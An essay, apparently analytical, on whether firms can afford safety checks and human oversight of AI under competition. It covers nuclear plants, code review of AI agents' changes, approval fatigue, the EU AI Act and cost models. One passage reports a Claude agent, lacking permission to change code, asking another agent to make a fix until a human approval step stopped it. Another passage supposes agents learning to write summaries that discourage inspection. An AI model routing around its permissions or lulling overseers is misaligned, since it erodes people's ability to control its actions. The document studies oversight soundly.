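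Regulation can also keep a practice well above the legal minimum. US rules have required employers to keep workers' radiation exposure as low as reasonably achievable, even when already below the limit. Mother Jones' *As Nuclear Reactors Proliferate, Trump Is Scaling Back Rules That Protect Workers* (2026) reports that such safeguards have kept exposure at Energy Department facilities far below the department's limits, and that workers could receive up to five times more radiation without them. Most of the changes it describes concern that department rather than commercial power stations, but they suggest that employers might not keep exposure so low on their own.

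Reactors, however, compete with coal and gas plants, which do not have to follow the NRC's nuclear safety rules. Reactors could afford the extra expense because their fuel cost only about $7 per megawatt-hour, compared with $48 for gas, in the figures Davis and Wolfram use. Hausman describes the resulting operating profits as tremendous.

Some reactors lost this advantage. The energy company Dominion agreed in 2003 to pay $220 million for the Kewaunee reactor in Wisconsin, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Power Plant Purchases, Mergers and Management Rationalisation*. Idaho National Laboratory lists Kewaunee and Vermont Yankee, another plant with a competitive owner, among those that closed early for economic reasons. In the terms used for concrete plants, regulation blocked treatment, because owners couldn't legally drop the required practices, but it didn't prevent selection,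 because plants could still close.

### When one owner's accident costs the others

Reactor owners also have reason to care about each other's safety, because an accident at one plant can hurt owners who had no part in it. *Optimal Response to Shift in Regulatory Regime* (Rust and Rothwell, 1995) treats the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania as having suddenly and permanently tightened safety regulation for the whole industry. State commissions also became more likely to refuse to let utilities recover their operating costs.

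The Price-Anderson Act, the law on nuclear liability, also spreads the cost of an accident across the industry. Each owner buys private insurance, and if the damage exceeds that coverage, every reactor's owner has to contribute up to a fixed amount. The Act caps the industry's total liability.

An owner bears only a small share of the harm an accident does to the whole industry, so that harm is a weak reason to run its own plant carefully. Suppose an accident costs the industry $10 billion in contributions and stricter regulation, spread evenly over 100 reactors. An owner with one reactor bears $100 million and has no financial reason to consider the $9.9 billion that falls on the others. An owner with 17 reactors bears $1.7 billion, so consolidation may have helped a little. Private insurance adds only a small incentive. When it covered $160 million, the average premium was about $800,000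 a year, and a bad safety record could raise it by up to 30 percent, or about $240,000, which a two-reactor plant loses in a little over two idle hours.

An accident at one nuclear plant can hurt the owners of the others, so each owner has a strong reason to want someone to check on the rest. After Three Mile Island, owners set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects its members' plants. But an owner can support strict inspection of everyone while hoping to get away with doing less at its own plant.

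Owners seem most willing to pay for safety that protects their own reactor. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Price-Anderson and Nuclear Safety Good Buys (or Good Byes?)* draws on Kenneth Bergeron's book *Tritium on Ice*, which describes how owners of plants with small containment buildings took expensive measures to make certain accidents less likely but were reluctant to improve how the containment would perform if an accident happened. A stronger building mostly protects other people, because the owner has already lost the reactor by the time the core has melted.

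Under regulation, customers paid for safety whether or not it earned back its cost. The sales removed that guarantee, but owners still lost revenue when reactors broke down, and the NRC still enforced its rules. None of these arrangements is the same as paying for safety out of slack. The new owners' large profits might have paid for some further safety measures, but the studies don't separate those from the rest. Safety at the sold reactors is therefore poor evidence that firms will pay for a practice that neither earns back its cost nor is required by law.

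### Fewer staff, and perhaps less checking

The new owners employed fewer people. In Davis and Wolfram's draft, average employment fell by 18 percent at six sold plants between the late 1990s and 2002, compared with about 6.5 percent at 24 plants that utilities kept. Six plants are too few for a proper statistical test, and staff numbers were falling anyway. *Manpower equals megawatts*, a 1993 conference paper from a services company, describes serious staff cuts at virtually all nuclear utilities under pressure from state commissions. The Bureau of Labor Statistics attributes most of the fall in power-generation jobs between 1990 and 2000 to deregulation and competition.

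Staff cuts at gas-fired plants were larger. Shanefelter estimates that competitive owners employed 30 to 70 percent fewer people than utilities did at similar plants. In California, managers and union representatives told her that new owners had eliminated about 40 percent of the workforce. The owners had also broadened job descriptions, as the iron ore mines had done, and largely ended apprenticeships. Her data exclude contractors, who may have taken over some of the work.

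Shanefelter left nuclear plants out of her estimates, partly because safety rules affect their staffing. The NRC, for example, requires a minimum number of licensed operators on each shift, so an owner can't cut below that number to save money. Such rules may explain why the cuts at nuclear plants were smaller, although the two sets of figures come from different methods.

None of these figures counts inspectors separately from clerks, so they can't show whether the remaining staff did less checking. Any reduction in checking had no clear effect on emergency shutdowns. The owners may have cut jobs that contributed little to safety, or the remaining workers may have taken over the checks. The owners may also have dropped checks that matter only once in several decades.

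### Accidents too rare to count

A severe accident is the main danger at a nuclear plant, and these studies can't measure its probability. If the chance were 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year, 48 reactors would have about a 5 percent chance of at least one severe accident over ten years. If the sales had made the risk ten times greater, that chance would be about 38 percent, and there would still most likely be no accident.

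Hausman therefore has to assume that plants with fewer small failures also have a lower risk of disaster. This is reasonable for failures caused by poor maintenance, but less so for safeguards that help only in a severe accident, such as a stronger containment building, because neglecting them wouldn't cause small failures.

She also warns that her results may not apply to a plant that is about to close, since its owner has few future profits to protect and may skip repairs. Vermont Yankee came close to this situation in 2013, the year before it closed. Vermont Public's *Vermont Yankee To Lay Off 30 Workers* (2013) reports that the plant's owner, Entergy, was cutting about 800 of its 15,000 jobs, including 30 at the plant, after disappointing earnings.

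### Injuries at firms short of cash

Workplace injuries are common enough for researchers to measure how financial pressure affects them. *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016) found that injury rates rise when firms have more debt or unexpectedly run short of cash, and fall when firms receive unexpected cash. Here firms do seem to pay for some safety out of slack, and to cut back when it runs out.

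Cohn and Wardlaw also found that firms with higher injury rates are worth substantially less. If the injuries cause the loss in value, these firms are cutting safety measures that would have paid for themselves. In Canadian Occupational Safety's *Debt linked to workplace injuries*, Wardlaw explains that firms short of cash often pay their debts at the expense of "softer claims that are more difficult to value". Cyert and March likewise expected such firms to cut activities whose benefits are hard to calculate.

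Lenders can also press firms to cut costs. Many loan contracts contain covenants, which are promises such as keeping debt below a certain level, and a firm that breaks one gives its creditors more power over its spending. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) finds that injuries and illnesses increase after creditors use this power, and attributes the increase to the cost cutting they demand.

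The reactor owners were under pressure too, but they had large operating profits, and a breakdown cost them money within the hour. A firm that puts off replacing a worn machine guard may go years without an injury, and the injured worker bears part of the loss. The furniture maker's inspector is more like the machine guard than the reactor. Even if he costs $2.70 a chair and saves $3 in returns and repairs, his wages are due this month and most of the savings come later, so a firm that can't borrow may have to let him go.

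## Human review of AI output in software and other firms

Software companies have published unusually detailed accounts of how engineers check AI-written code, a job much like that of the furniture maker's inspector. Much of the code comes from agents, AI systems that carry out a task in many steps, such as reading files, running commands and editing a program. An agent usually submits its work as a pull request, a proposed change that takes effect only when someone merges it into the program.

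### Approving, watching and sampling

A developer can oversee an AI agent by approving each action before the agent takes it. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, worked this way by default until August 2026. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes developers making dozens or hundreds of these decisions a day. Answering 200 requests a day takes 50 minutes at 15 seconds each and over three hours at a minute each, and the agent has to wait for every answer.

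A developer can instead let the agent work and step in when something looks wrong. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* quotes Kai Zhou, a software engineer at a company that uses Claude Code, who usually runs three or four sessions at once and checks in on them. An automated check blocks actions that look risky. Working this way takes less of his time and keeps the agents running, but a mistake the check misses may cause damage before he looks.

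Managers can also review totals, such as how many changes the company later had to undo, and read a sample of the work. Clinton explains in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* that the company logs every automated approval and that people review a sample weighted toward the riskier ones. If reading a change takes 20 minutes, reading 1,000 takes 333 hours, while reading a 5 percent sample takes about 17. But if one of the 1,000 changes is harmful, a random 5 percent sample has only a 5 percent chance of including it, and the change may have been running for days before anyone reads it.

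### Why review became the bottleneck

AI has increased the amount of code much faster than the number of people who can read it. Google generates 75 percent of its new code with AI and has developers review it afterward, according to The Decoder's *75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. The share was 25 percent in October 2024. Anthropic's share is higher. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (October 2026) cites a securities filing in which the company reported that its daily code per engineer was over 45 times the 2024 level. Anthropic's earlier *When AI builds itself* gave a figure of 8 times the 2021–2025 level.

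Suppose each engineer used to spend four hours a week reviewing colleagues' code. At the same pace, eight times as much code would take 32 hours, and 45 times as much would take 180, more than the 168 hours in a week. No company could absorb an increase of this size by asking its reviewers to work a bit harder, even though some code needs little reading and the amount of code is a poor measure of useful work.

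Both companies noticed the strain well before that point. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* described review as a bottleneck when code per engineer at the company had only tripled. Its customers reported the same problem, saying that many changes were skimmed rather than read closely. Boonstra (2026), a software engineer at Google, found that the slow step had moved from writing code to reviewing and integrating it.

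Code from AI also seems to need slightly more discussion. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8 percent more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code. The extra work is unevenly spread. *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) reports that 28.3 percent of a sample of 33,707 changes by agents merged instantly. Others led to long exchanges in which the agent sometimes gave up when a reviewer made a subjective criticism. The paper's model predicts which changes will be laborious from simple features such as their size and file types. A team that looked at the fifth of changes the model ranks highest would find 69 percent of the laborious ones. These aren't necessarily the dangerous ones, so the model is better suited to saving reviewers' time than to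 preventing accidents.

Firms have mostly responded by having AI do more of the reviewing. On GitHub, a site where programmers share code, the median wait for a first AI review of an AI agent's change was between 1.2 and 4.7 minutes, depending on whether the same company's product both wrote and reviewed the change (*AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, 2026). Anthropic priced its more thorough automated review at $15 to $25. If an engineer costs $100 an hour, that pays for 9 to 15 minutes of their time. An automated review can therefore be much cheaper than a careful human one, and it doesn't have to wait for a person to be available.

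### How much AI-generated code people check

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) compared changes by AI agents with changes by people in the same GitHub projects. Agents' changes received a recorded review 71 percent of the time, slightly more often than people's changes did. The reviewers were often AI systems too.

| Who reviewed the changes that got a review | Changes by agents | Changes by people |
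|---|---|---|
| AI only | 57.6% | 52.9% |
| People and AI | 34.3% | 21.9% |
| People only | 8.1% | 25.2% |

A person left a recorded review on about 30 percent of all the agents' changes (0.71 × 0.424). Some of these reviewers were directing the work more than checking it. About 26 percent of human comments on agents' changes were instructions to an agent, compared with under 2 percent on changes by people.

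A person can read a change carefully and merge it without comment, so 30 percent is a minimum. The same uncertainty affects *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026), which examined 364 merged changes by hand and found no sign in 79 percent of them that anyone had asked for a revision or edited the code. The figure varied greatly by tool. People had visibly intervened in 29 of 49 changes from GitHub's agent Copilot, but in only one of 167 from OpenAI's Codex. Programmers are unlikely to be that much more careless with one product than another. Some of them may have checked the code before submitting it, which would leave no public record.

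*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that the share of projects merging all of their AI agents' changes without review fell from 34 percent in May 2025 to 13 percent in February 2026. But agents' changes merged faster than people's in every month, and the data don't measure how closely anyone read them.

People also seem to keep some control when AI does the reviewing. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, 2026) found that changes with only AI reviewers were merged 45 percent of the time, compared with 68 percent for those with only human reviewers. This could mean that AI reviewers are stricter, or that nobody cared enough about many of these changes to read or merge them.

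All of these projects are public, and many have no paying customers or competitors. They are better evidence of what programmers do when nobody requires a review than of how competition affects a firm.

### What firms have kept and dropped

Trellis (2026) reports that people there still review almost all code before merging it, except for low-stakes changes such as documentation and updates to internal tools. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) reports that about 88 percent of code changes at Google DeepMind still needed a human to steer or contribute. Steering an agent is different from checking its work, so this figure isn't a rate of review.

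Anthropic has gone further in reducing human review. When it introduced its automated reviewer to customers, it left people to approve changes. Wang and two colleagues (2026) explain in *How the Claude Code team does code review* that by October 2026 the team was trying to minimize human review time without increasing outages or the number of changes it had to undo. Every change goes through automated tests and several AI reviewers. A classifier then sets the amount of human approval, which can be none, based on the change's risk. Clinton writes that the company reserves human review for regulated or truly critical code, and that some of its codebases still require strict human approval.

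According to *Claude Reviewing Claude*, by a developer who blogs as paddo (2026), the number of merged changes more than doubled between June and September 2026, while the share that the team had to undo fell by over 40 percent. If the number of merged changes exactly doubled and the share undone fell by exactly 40 percent, the number of undone changes still rose by a fifth (2 × 0.6 = 1.2). Clinton also estimates that the automated reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past outages of the company's chatbot.

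But a team only undoes a change after somebody notices that it is faulty, so some faults may last longer if fewer people read the code. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports the team's view that nobody keeps the whole program in mind. Similarly, emergency shutdowns at nuclear plants could become rarer while acid ate away the lid of a reactor.

paddo looked for faults that Anthropic's model had missed. On 51 occasions he had a second company's model, or at least a different model, review a change that Claude had already passed, and 29 times it found what he considered a serious bug. These were one developer's own changes, and he may have asked for a second opinion mainly on difficult ones, so 57 percent is not an estimate of how often Claude's reviews fail. It does suggest that an AI reviewer can share the blind spots of the AI that wrote the code.

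Human approval has also stopped actions that the count of undone changes leaves out. One of Anthropic's Claude agents could investigate outages but had no permission to change code. After an upgrade, it asked another Claude agent over the company's chat system to make a fix, and a human approval step caught this. Clinton concludes that a company should limit what an agent can reach, including other agents, instead of relying on the instructions it gives the agent.

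Results at other firms are mixed. Intercom, which makes customer-service software, approves 19 percent of its changes automatically. Clinton reports that its deployments doubled while downtime from faulty changes fell by 35 percent. ZURB's *Intercom AI-approved code ships five times faster with fewer reverts* adds that the company reverses a smaller share of these changes than of those approved by people. But Intercom assigns reviewers by risk score, so the AI presumably gets the easier changes. At Honeycomb, which makes software-monitoring tools, merges on peak weekdays rose from about 30 to 74 as AI took over most of the coding. Honeycomb's *30 to 70 PRs a Day* reports that incidents grew roughly in line with the number of changes, so each change was about as safe as before but the company had more failures to deal with. It now aims to make each failure easy to contain.

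These firms have all reduced or redirected human review because it slowed them down, and none describes being close to failure. In the terms used for concrete plants, this looks like treatment rather than selection. Competition may not be the only cause, since a monopolist would also want its software sooner.

### When approval becomes routine

A firm can also cut the cost of each review without changing its rules. Say an engineer spends five hours a week reviewing ten changes, or 30 minutes on each. If the number of changes triples and the hours stay the same, each gets ten minutes, but the firm can still truthfully report that a person approves every change.

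Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users approved 97 percent of requests for single actions but rejected 39 percent of plans. The high approval rate could be sensible if nearly all of the actions were harmless, so Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to do a coding task and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

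At a 5 percent catch rate, 19 out of 20 dangerous commands get through, each with a record that a human approved it. The testers worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects, so they had less to lose than an ordinary developer. Anthropic also published the results to explain why it was replacing these requests with an automated check. But users' behavior also suggests that the requests are a weak check, because 62 percent of users had at some point turned them off or told Claude Code to stop asking about a common type of command.

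*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that such lapses are a predictable result of how companies design agents. The person using an agent has to do their own work and also judge whether each of the agent's steps is safe. Agents produce plans, commands and explanations faster than anyone can read them, and people tend to accept a computer's suggestion even when it is wrong. Experienced developers take shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will do what its plan describes or that code is correct if it passes its tests.

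Mitchell and colleagues' larger claim is that "oversight degrades the overseer." It extends psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument about industrial automation. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared the operator is to step in during a rare emergency. Mitchell and colleagues add that companies may train agents on users' approvals. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, agents could learn to write smooth summaries that discourage close inspection.

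The evidence for fatigue within a working session is fairly good, but the evidence that months of using AI make people worse at supervising it is thinner. Mitchell and colleagues draw on research into earlier kinds of automation, developers' own accounts of losing concentration, and an early study of brain activity in people who wrote essays with AI. Their paper is a review and a call for action, and doesn't measure how the same reviewers perform over time. To the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, they reply that agents take actions rather than only returning pages to read.

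Most of their remedies would make oversight more expensive. They recommend breaks, rotating staff between tasks, regular practice without AI, and planting known errors to test whether reviewers are still paying attention. They would also stop rewarding reviewers for how much they review. One exception is having the agent finish a sensible unit of work and present it all at once, which reduces interruptions. The 39 percent rejection rate for plans offers some support for this, although plans probably also give people more to disagree with.

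### Checking that repeats the work

Even with an attentive reviewer, AI may save a firm little work. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (Relins and Birks, 2026) makes this argument about British policing. Older AI tools gave an officer a score, such as the probability that someone would reoffend, and the officer added what he knew about the case. A general-purpose model that summarizes a case file does the analyst's own job, and someone has to read the file to check whether the summary leaves out something important.

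Suppose a summary takes an analyst 60 minutes to write. With AI, she spends 5 minutes on instructions and then checks the result. If checking takes 15 minutes, she saves 40. If she has to read the whole file and work out the right answer herself, checking takes 60 minutes, and the task takes 5 minutes longer than it would have without AI. Relins and Birks conclude that police forces can get the promised savings only to the extent that they relax the checking.

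That seems too strong as a general rule, because checking is often easier than doing. A reader can compare a quotation with its source without having written the summary, and a programmer can run tests on code that would have taken days to write. Relins and Birks cite a 2025 study in which code that passed its tests was frequently still unfit for use, but this only means that tests don't replace all of the reading. Their argument is strongest for omissions and questions of judgment, where nothing in the output reveals the mistake. They also argue from the nature of the task and offer no measurements of how long officers take.

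Any firm that reserves human review for risky cases may have trouble identifying them. The risk depends on how people later use a document, which the person or program sorting the cases may not know. For example, an incident summary may look like routine paperwork until a supervisor relies on it to decide whether a child needs protection.

In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) held workshops where they asked psychologists and computer scientists to check an AI system's grading of student tests. Participants had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this frustrating and ineffective. Others preferred to work out where the AI tended to go wrong, or to concentrate on borderline grades. The workshops illustrate why a reviewer with too little time is better off choosing what to read,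 but they don't establish how long proper checking takes, because the researchers set the time limit and only a handful of people took part.

### Firms outside the software industry

How much review a firm keeps also depends on how badly a failure would hurt it. Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, interviewed 18 senior practitioners in fields such as banking, defense, insurance and aviation. One was designing driver-assistance systems with a target of one failure per 100 million hours. Another worked for a government ministry where 94 percent of staff used AI daily while officials were still writing the rules for it. Bosch and colleagues treat human oversight as a matter of degree, since more than a task needs only slows people down.

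The payments company Klarna shifted much of its customer service from people to an AI assistant, then partly reversed course. In February 2024 it announced that the assistant had handled two-thirds of chats in its first month, the equivalent of 700 full-time agents, and resolved queries in under 2 minutes instead of 11. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given cost too much weight and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a person, but it kept the assistant.

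Klarna's staff had been answering customers, not checking an AI system, so the case is only partly comparable. But a person customers can reach does correct the AI's mistakes, and Klarna evidently decided that this was worth paying for. It could learn this fairly quickly because dissatisfied customers complain. If an AI system wrongly refuses a customer a loan, the customer may never learn of the mistake, so a lender that cut its reviewers would get less warning.

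### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Under Article 14, companies that supply these systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be aware of the tendency to trust it too much. Under Article 26, an organization that uses such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

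High-risk uses under the EU AI Act include hiring, grading students, deciding who gets credit, pricing life and health insurance, and several police tasks. AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products, such as medical devices, also counts. Writing ordinary software and answering customers' questions are not on the list. The Act therefore doesn't oblige Anthropic to have an engineer read Claude's code, or Klarna to keep people on its help desk.

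The Act originally set these duties to begin on August 2, 2026 for the listed uses and on August 2, 2027 for AI in regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the two dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. On either timetable, these duties can't be the reason software firms were reviewing AI-generated code in 2025 and 2026.

The law could protect oversight in the uses it covers, as nuclear regulation protected safety, by imposing the cost on every competitor. But Article 14 doesn't set a minimum time per decision or a share of errors that reviewers must catch. If reviewers at one insurer spend 10 minutes on each decision and those at a rival spend 15 seconds, both can produce a record of human approval. The rival's oversight may well be ineffective, but a regulator would have to test the reviewers, for instance with planted errors, to prove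 it.

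## Whether slack could pay for human oversight: a worked estimate

Competition might force firms to drop human oversight of AI even when their managers want to keep it. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that firms with strict oversight would probably be at a significant disadvantage against rivals that hand substantial control to AI systems, and might become uncompetitive. They expect AI to make better and faster decisions about investments and supply chains. They also doubt that people could oversee AI labor closely in any case, because there will be too much of it and it will work too fast.

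The slack argument is about the size of the disadvantage, which Kulveit and colleagues don't estimate. In American manufacturing, the plant at the 75th percentile makes about 70 percent more from the same inputs than the plant at the 25th. Indian weaving mills went without improvements that would have raised their productivity by 17 percent, and the Great Lakes iron ore mines kept work rules for decades that probably lowered their productivity by more than that. The wages of a few people who check an AI system look small next to these gaps. So a firm that cared about oversight could pay for it for years, even if the checking never recovered any of its cost.

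The argument is convincing if AI does a small part of a firm's work. It gets weaker as AI does more.

### The cost of review as automation spreads

Suppose two firms each spend $100 to make a unit of output, and both automate the same share of their work. (All of these figures are invented.) AI does a task for 10 percent of what it used to cost, and having a person review the result costs another 40 percent. One firm reviews everything and the other reviews nothing. If *a* is the share of the original costs that they automate, the firm without review spends 100 − 90*a* and the firm with review spends 100 − 50*a*, so the ratio of their costs is

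(100 − 50*a*) ÷ (100 − 90*a*).

| Share of original costs automated | Cost without review | Cost with review | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $95.50 | $97.50 | 1.02 |
| 20% | $82.00 | $90.00 | 1.10 |
| 50% | $55.00 | $75.00 | 1.36 |
| 68% | $38.80 | $66.00 | 1.70 |
| 100% | $10.00 | $50.00 | 5.00 |

Review is a smaller burden than the furniture maker's inspector when the share is 5 percent. When the share rises to 50 percent, the review bill grows tenfold, but the percentage gap between the firms grows about 17-fold because the rival's other costs have also fallen. The table gives shares of costs, which can be much lower than AI's share of a visible task. For example, a company whose AI writes three-quarters of its code still pays for sales, support and offices.

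If the product still sells for $105, a firm that automates half its work and reviews all of it earns a profit of $30 a unit, up from $5 before AI. Cyert and March argue that slack builds up in good years, and this would be one, so it would be the easiest time to hire reviewers. But once the other firm, with costs of $55, starts cutting its price to win customers, the firm with review may have to match the lower price, and below $75 it loses money on every unit.

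### Why 1.70 is only a yardstick

The ratio reaches 1.70, the gap between the 75th and 25th percentiles in manufacturing, when the firms have automated about 68 percent of their costs. That level of automation is not a strict cutoff between affordable and unaffordable review.

A quarter of plants are less productive than the one at the 25th percentile, so some firms survive with wider gaps. But some of the less productive plants may survive because their labor is cheap, and much of the 1.70 gap isn't excess cost. If only a tenth of the log gap is excess cost, that is about 5.5 percent, and the firm with review exceeds it once it has automated 12 percent of its costs.

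The firm may also have other cost disadvantages, which compound with the cost of review. If its costs were already 1.3 times its rival's and both automate half their work, review raises the ratio to about 1.77 (1.3 × 1.36).

The answer depends just as much on the cost of review. Keeping the cost of the AI itself at 10 percent gives these ratios:

| Cost of review, as a share of the task's old cost | Ratio at 5% automated | At 50% | At 100% | Share automated when the ratio passes 1.70 |
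|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.00 | 1.05 | 1.50 | never |
| 10% | 1.01 | 1.09 | 2.00 | 96% |
| 20% | 1.01 | 1.18 | 3.00 | 84% |
| 40% | 1.02 | 1.36 | 5.00 | 68% |
| 80% | 1.04 | 1.73 | 9.00 | 49% |

If review costs less than 7 percent of the task's old cost, the ratio stays below 1.70 even when AI does everything.

The price of AI may also fall faster than the price of review. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) expect the cost of automating a task to keep dropping with the cost of computing, while the cost of verifying the result stays tied to human time. If AI does a task for 1 percent of its old cost instead of 10, and review still costs 40 percent, the ratio of cost with review to cost without it barely changes at half automation, from 1.36 to 1.40. At full automation it rises from 5 to 41. Gaps between manufacturing plants are not a useful guide to a ratio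 that large.

### When review pays for itself

So far the calculation has treated review as pure cost. It pays for itself if

error rate × share of errors caught × loss per error > cost of review.

A hypothetical engineering firm uses AI to draw up installation plans that used to cost $100 each. The AI now costs $10 a plan, and human review costs $40. Two percent of the plans contain a serious mistake, a reviewer catches 60 percent of these, and each mistake that gets through costs the firm $5,000 to fix. Review therefore avoids an average of 0.02 × 0.6 × $5,000, or $60, in correction costs per plan. Including the cost of mistakes, a plan costs $110 without review and $90 with it, so competition favors the firm that reviews.

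A marketing agency has the same error rate and equally good reviewers, but a mistake in a brochure costs it only $500. Reviewing a brochure costs $40 and saves $6 on average. The agency's total cost per brochure is $20 without review and $54 with it, so if it reviews anyway, the extra $34 has to come from slack.

Review could stop paying for itself at the engineering firm if the AI made fewer mistakes or the reviewers lost concentration. If the AI made mistakes in only 1 percent of plans, review would save $30 a plan, which is less than it costs, even though each mistake would be as serious as before. If reviewers caught only 13.6 percent of the mistakes, the rate at which Anthropic's testers refused dangerous commands, review would save $13.60 a plan. Reviewers can also reject good work, which adds to the cost.

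A firm can choose how much checking to do. *Agentic AI and Hallucinations* (2025) models extra checking as lowering the error rate exponentially, so each additional hour removes the same proportion of the remaining errors. Suppose every ten minutes of checking costs the engineering firm $10 and halves the remaining mistakes. The first ten minutes save $50, the next ten $25 and the next $12.50. Another ten would save only $6.25, so the firm stops after half an hour, when one plan in 400 still has a mistake. The first ten minutes would save the marketing agency only $5, so it does no checking.

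Slack therefore matters only for checking beyond what a firm would do for its own profit. This extra checking may be a small amount at the engineering firm, and it is all of the checking at the agency.

Reviewers also need a reason to stay careful, and Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon concluded in a 2025 working paper that providing one may become more expensive as AI gets better. For example, a reviewer might save $1 worth of effort by skimming a document, but lose his job if a mistake gets through. If one document in 100 contains a mistake, he will read carefully as long as the job is worth at least $100 more to him than his alternatives. If better AI reduces that to one in 10,000, the difference must be at least $10,000.

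### Whether the slack would still be there

The slack argument is based on gaps that existed under ordinary competition, and firms may not have the same money to spare under much stronger competition. Among concrete plants, a doubling of density removed about as much cost as an inspector adds. A rival that has automated half its work exerts far more pressure than another nearby concrete plant. In Leibenstein's model, each firm that automates without review would also push the others to cut costs.

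Some slack also disappears when the jobs that contained it are automated. Suppose $10 of the original $100 paid for spare staff and an easy pace, spread evenly over the firm's work. If the firm automates 5 percent of its work, it has $9.50 of this slack left to cover a review bill of $2. At 20 percent, the slack and the bill are both $8. At 50 percent, the slack is $5 and the bill is $20.

Human oversight would have to compete with other uses of the same money. Managers protected from takeovers seem to have spent it on higher pay and larger head offices, shareholders would prefer to have it themselves, and a firm adopting AI can spend it on more AI. Reviewers have one group of natural allies, the employees who would lose their jobs if the AI ran unchecked. But unlike the iron ore miners, reviewers can't stop production by going on strike, because an employer who doesn't value their work can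 let the AI carry on without them. Kulveit and colleagues expect unions in general to lose leverage once employers have AI as an alternative.

New firms are a further difficulty. A manager who wants a quiet life may keep the reviewers he inherited rather than dismiss them, but a founder starts with none. Kim and Koning (2026), in *AI-Native Firms*, compared startups built around AI with other startups of the same age and industry, using companies from the startup program Y Combinator and others backed by venture capital. The AI-native firms were 25 percent smaller, and their shares of managers and entry-level workers were each about 15 percent lower, yet investors valued them about as highly. UNC Kenan-Flagler's *Generative AI is changing how startups scale* describes a study of nearly 95,000 American startups, which similarly found that generative AI lets them raise money and reach milestones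 with fewer workers.

Neither study measured how much of the AI's work anyone checked. The AI-native firms also had a 13 percent larger share of engineers, who may be best able to check it. A valuation is a forecast by investors, so it doesn't establish that these firms can undercut anyone. Still, the studies make it more plausible that a competitor could appear without the staff an older firm would have used for review.

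### Two models of competition with AI

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, explain how firms could automate more than is good for their own profits. They model layoffs, not oversight, but the result matters here because slack comes partly from profits.

The model covers identical firms in one industry over one period, and in its basic version wages are fixed. Replacing a worker with AI saves a firm money, but the worker then spends less on the industry's product, and all the firms share the lost sales equally. If the wage is $100 and the AI costs $30, each replacement saves $70. If workers spend half their income on the product and recover 30 percent of any wage they lose, each replacement reduces the industry's sales by 0.5 × 0.7 × $100, or $35. With seven firms, the one that automates loses only $5 of those sales.

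Automation also gets harder as it spreads. Say fitting AI into the next task costs $1 for each percentage point of the work that the firm has already automated. A firm then automates 65 percent of its work, stopping when that cost reaches its $70 saving minus its $5 share of the lost sales. If the seven firms decided together, they would count the whole $35 of lost sales and stop at 35 percent. Automation would then add $6.13 to profit for every original job, compared with $1.63 when each firm decides alone.

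Nearly three-quarters of the money that might have paid for reviewers is lost, and every firm could foresee this. Automating to 65 percent is each firm's best choice whatever the others do, so a voluntary pact would not hold. Free entry doesn't help, since a firm with more rivals bears a smaller share of the damage. In an extension of the model where AI also produces more per task than a person does, each firm automates still further to take customers from its rivals, but the gains cancel out because they all do it. Firms would presumably face the same pressure to cut review that slows them down. Calculations like the one above, which compare one firm's costs with another's, leave this pressure out.

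The size of these effects depends on assumptions that are hard to accept for a single industry. Few workers spend half their income on what their own industry makes, and the basic model assumes that business owners spend nothing on it. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that the problem would be worse in a model with many industries, because layoffs in one would reduce spending in all of them. They acknowledge that the effect may be too small to detect if displaced workers find new jobs quickly.

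In *Organizing Intelligence*, Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) ask when firms would employ people at all. In their model, firms can rent as many copies of an AI as they like at a fixed price, while skilled people are scarce. Every active firm just breaks even, and no newcomer could enter at a profit. These assumptions rule out slack, so a firm that paid for review without getting more output from it would make a loss at once.

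People can still keep their jobs in this model, because a team with complementary skills may produce more for its cost than copies of an AI that outperforms each member. Coordination is especially valuable. Imas and colleagues cite estimates that doubling the number of AI agents on a task raises output by only about 40 to 60 percent, so a person who coordinates them can be worth a good wage. That person is also well placed to check the agents, though checking is a separate task.

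How suddenly people lose their jobs depends on whether they work in the same firms as AI. In one of the paper's examples they do, and employment of specialists falls smoothly from 4.58 to zero as the AI's skills improve. In another, people and AI work in separate firms, and all twelve specialists keep their jobs until AI-only firms become slightly cheaper, then lose them all at once. Imas and colleagues stress that these are scenarios, not forecasts.

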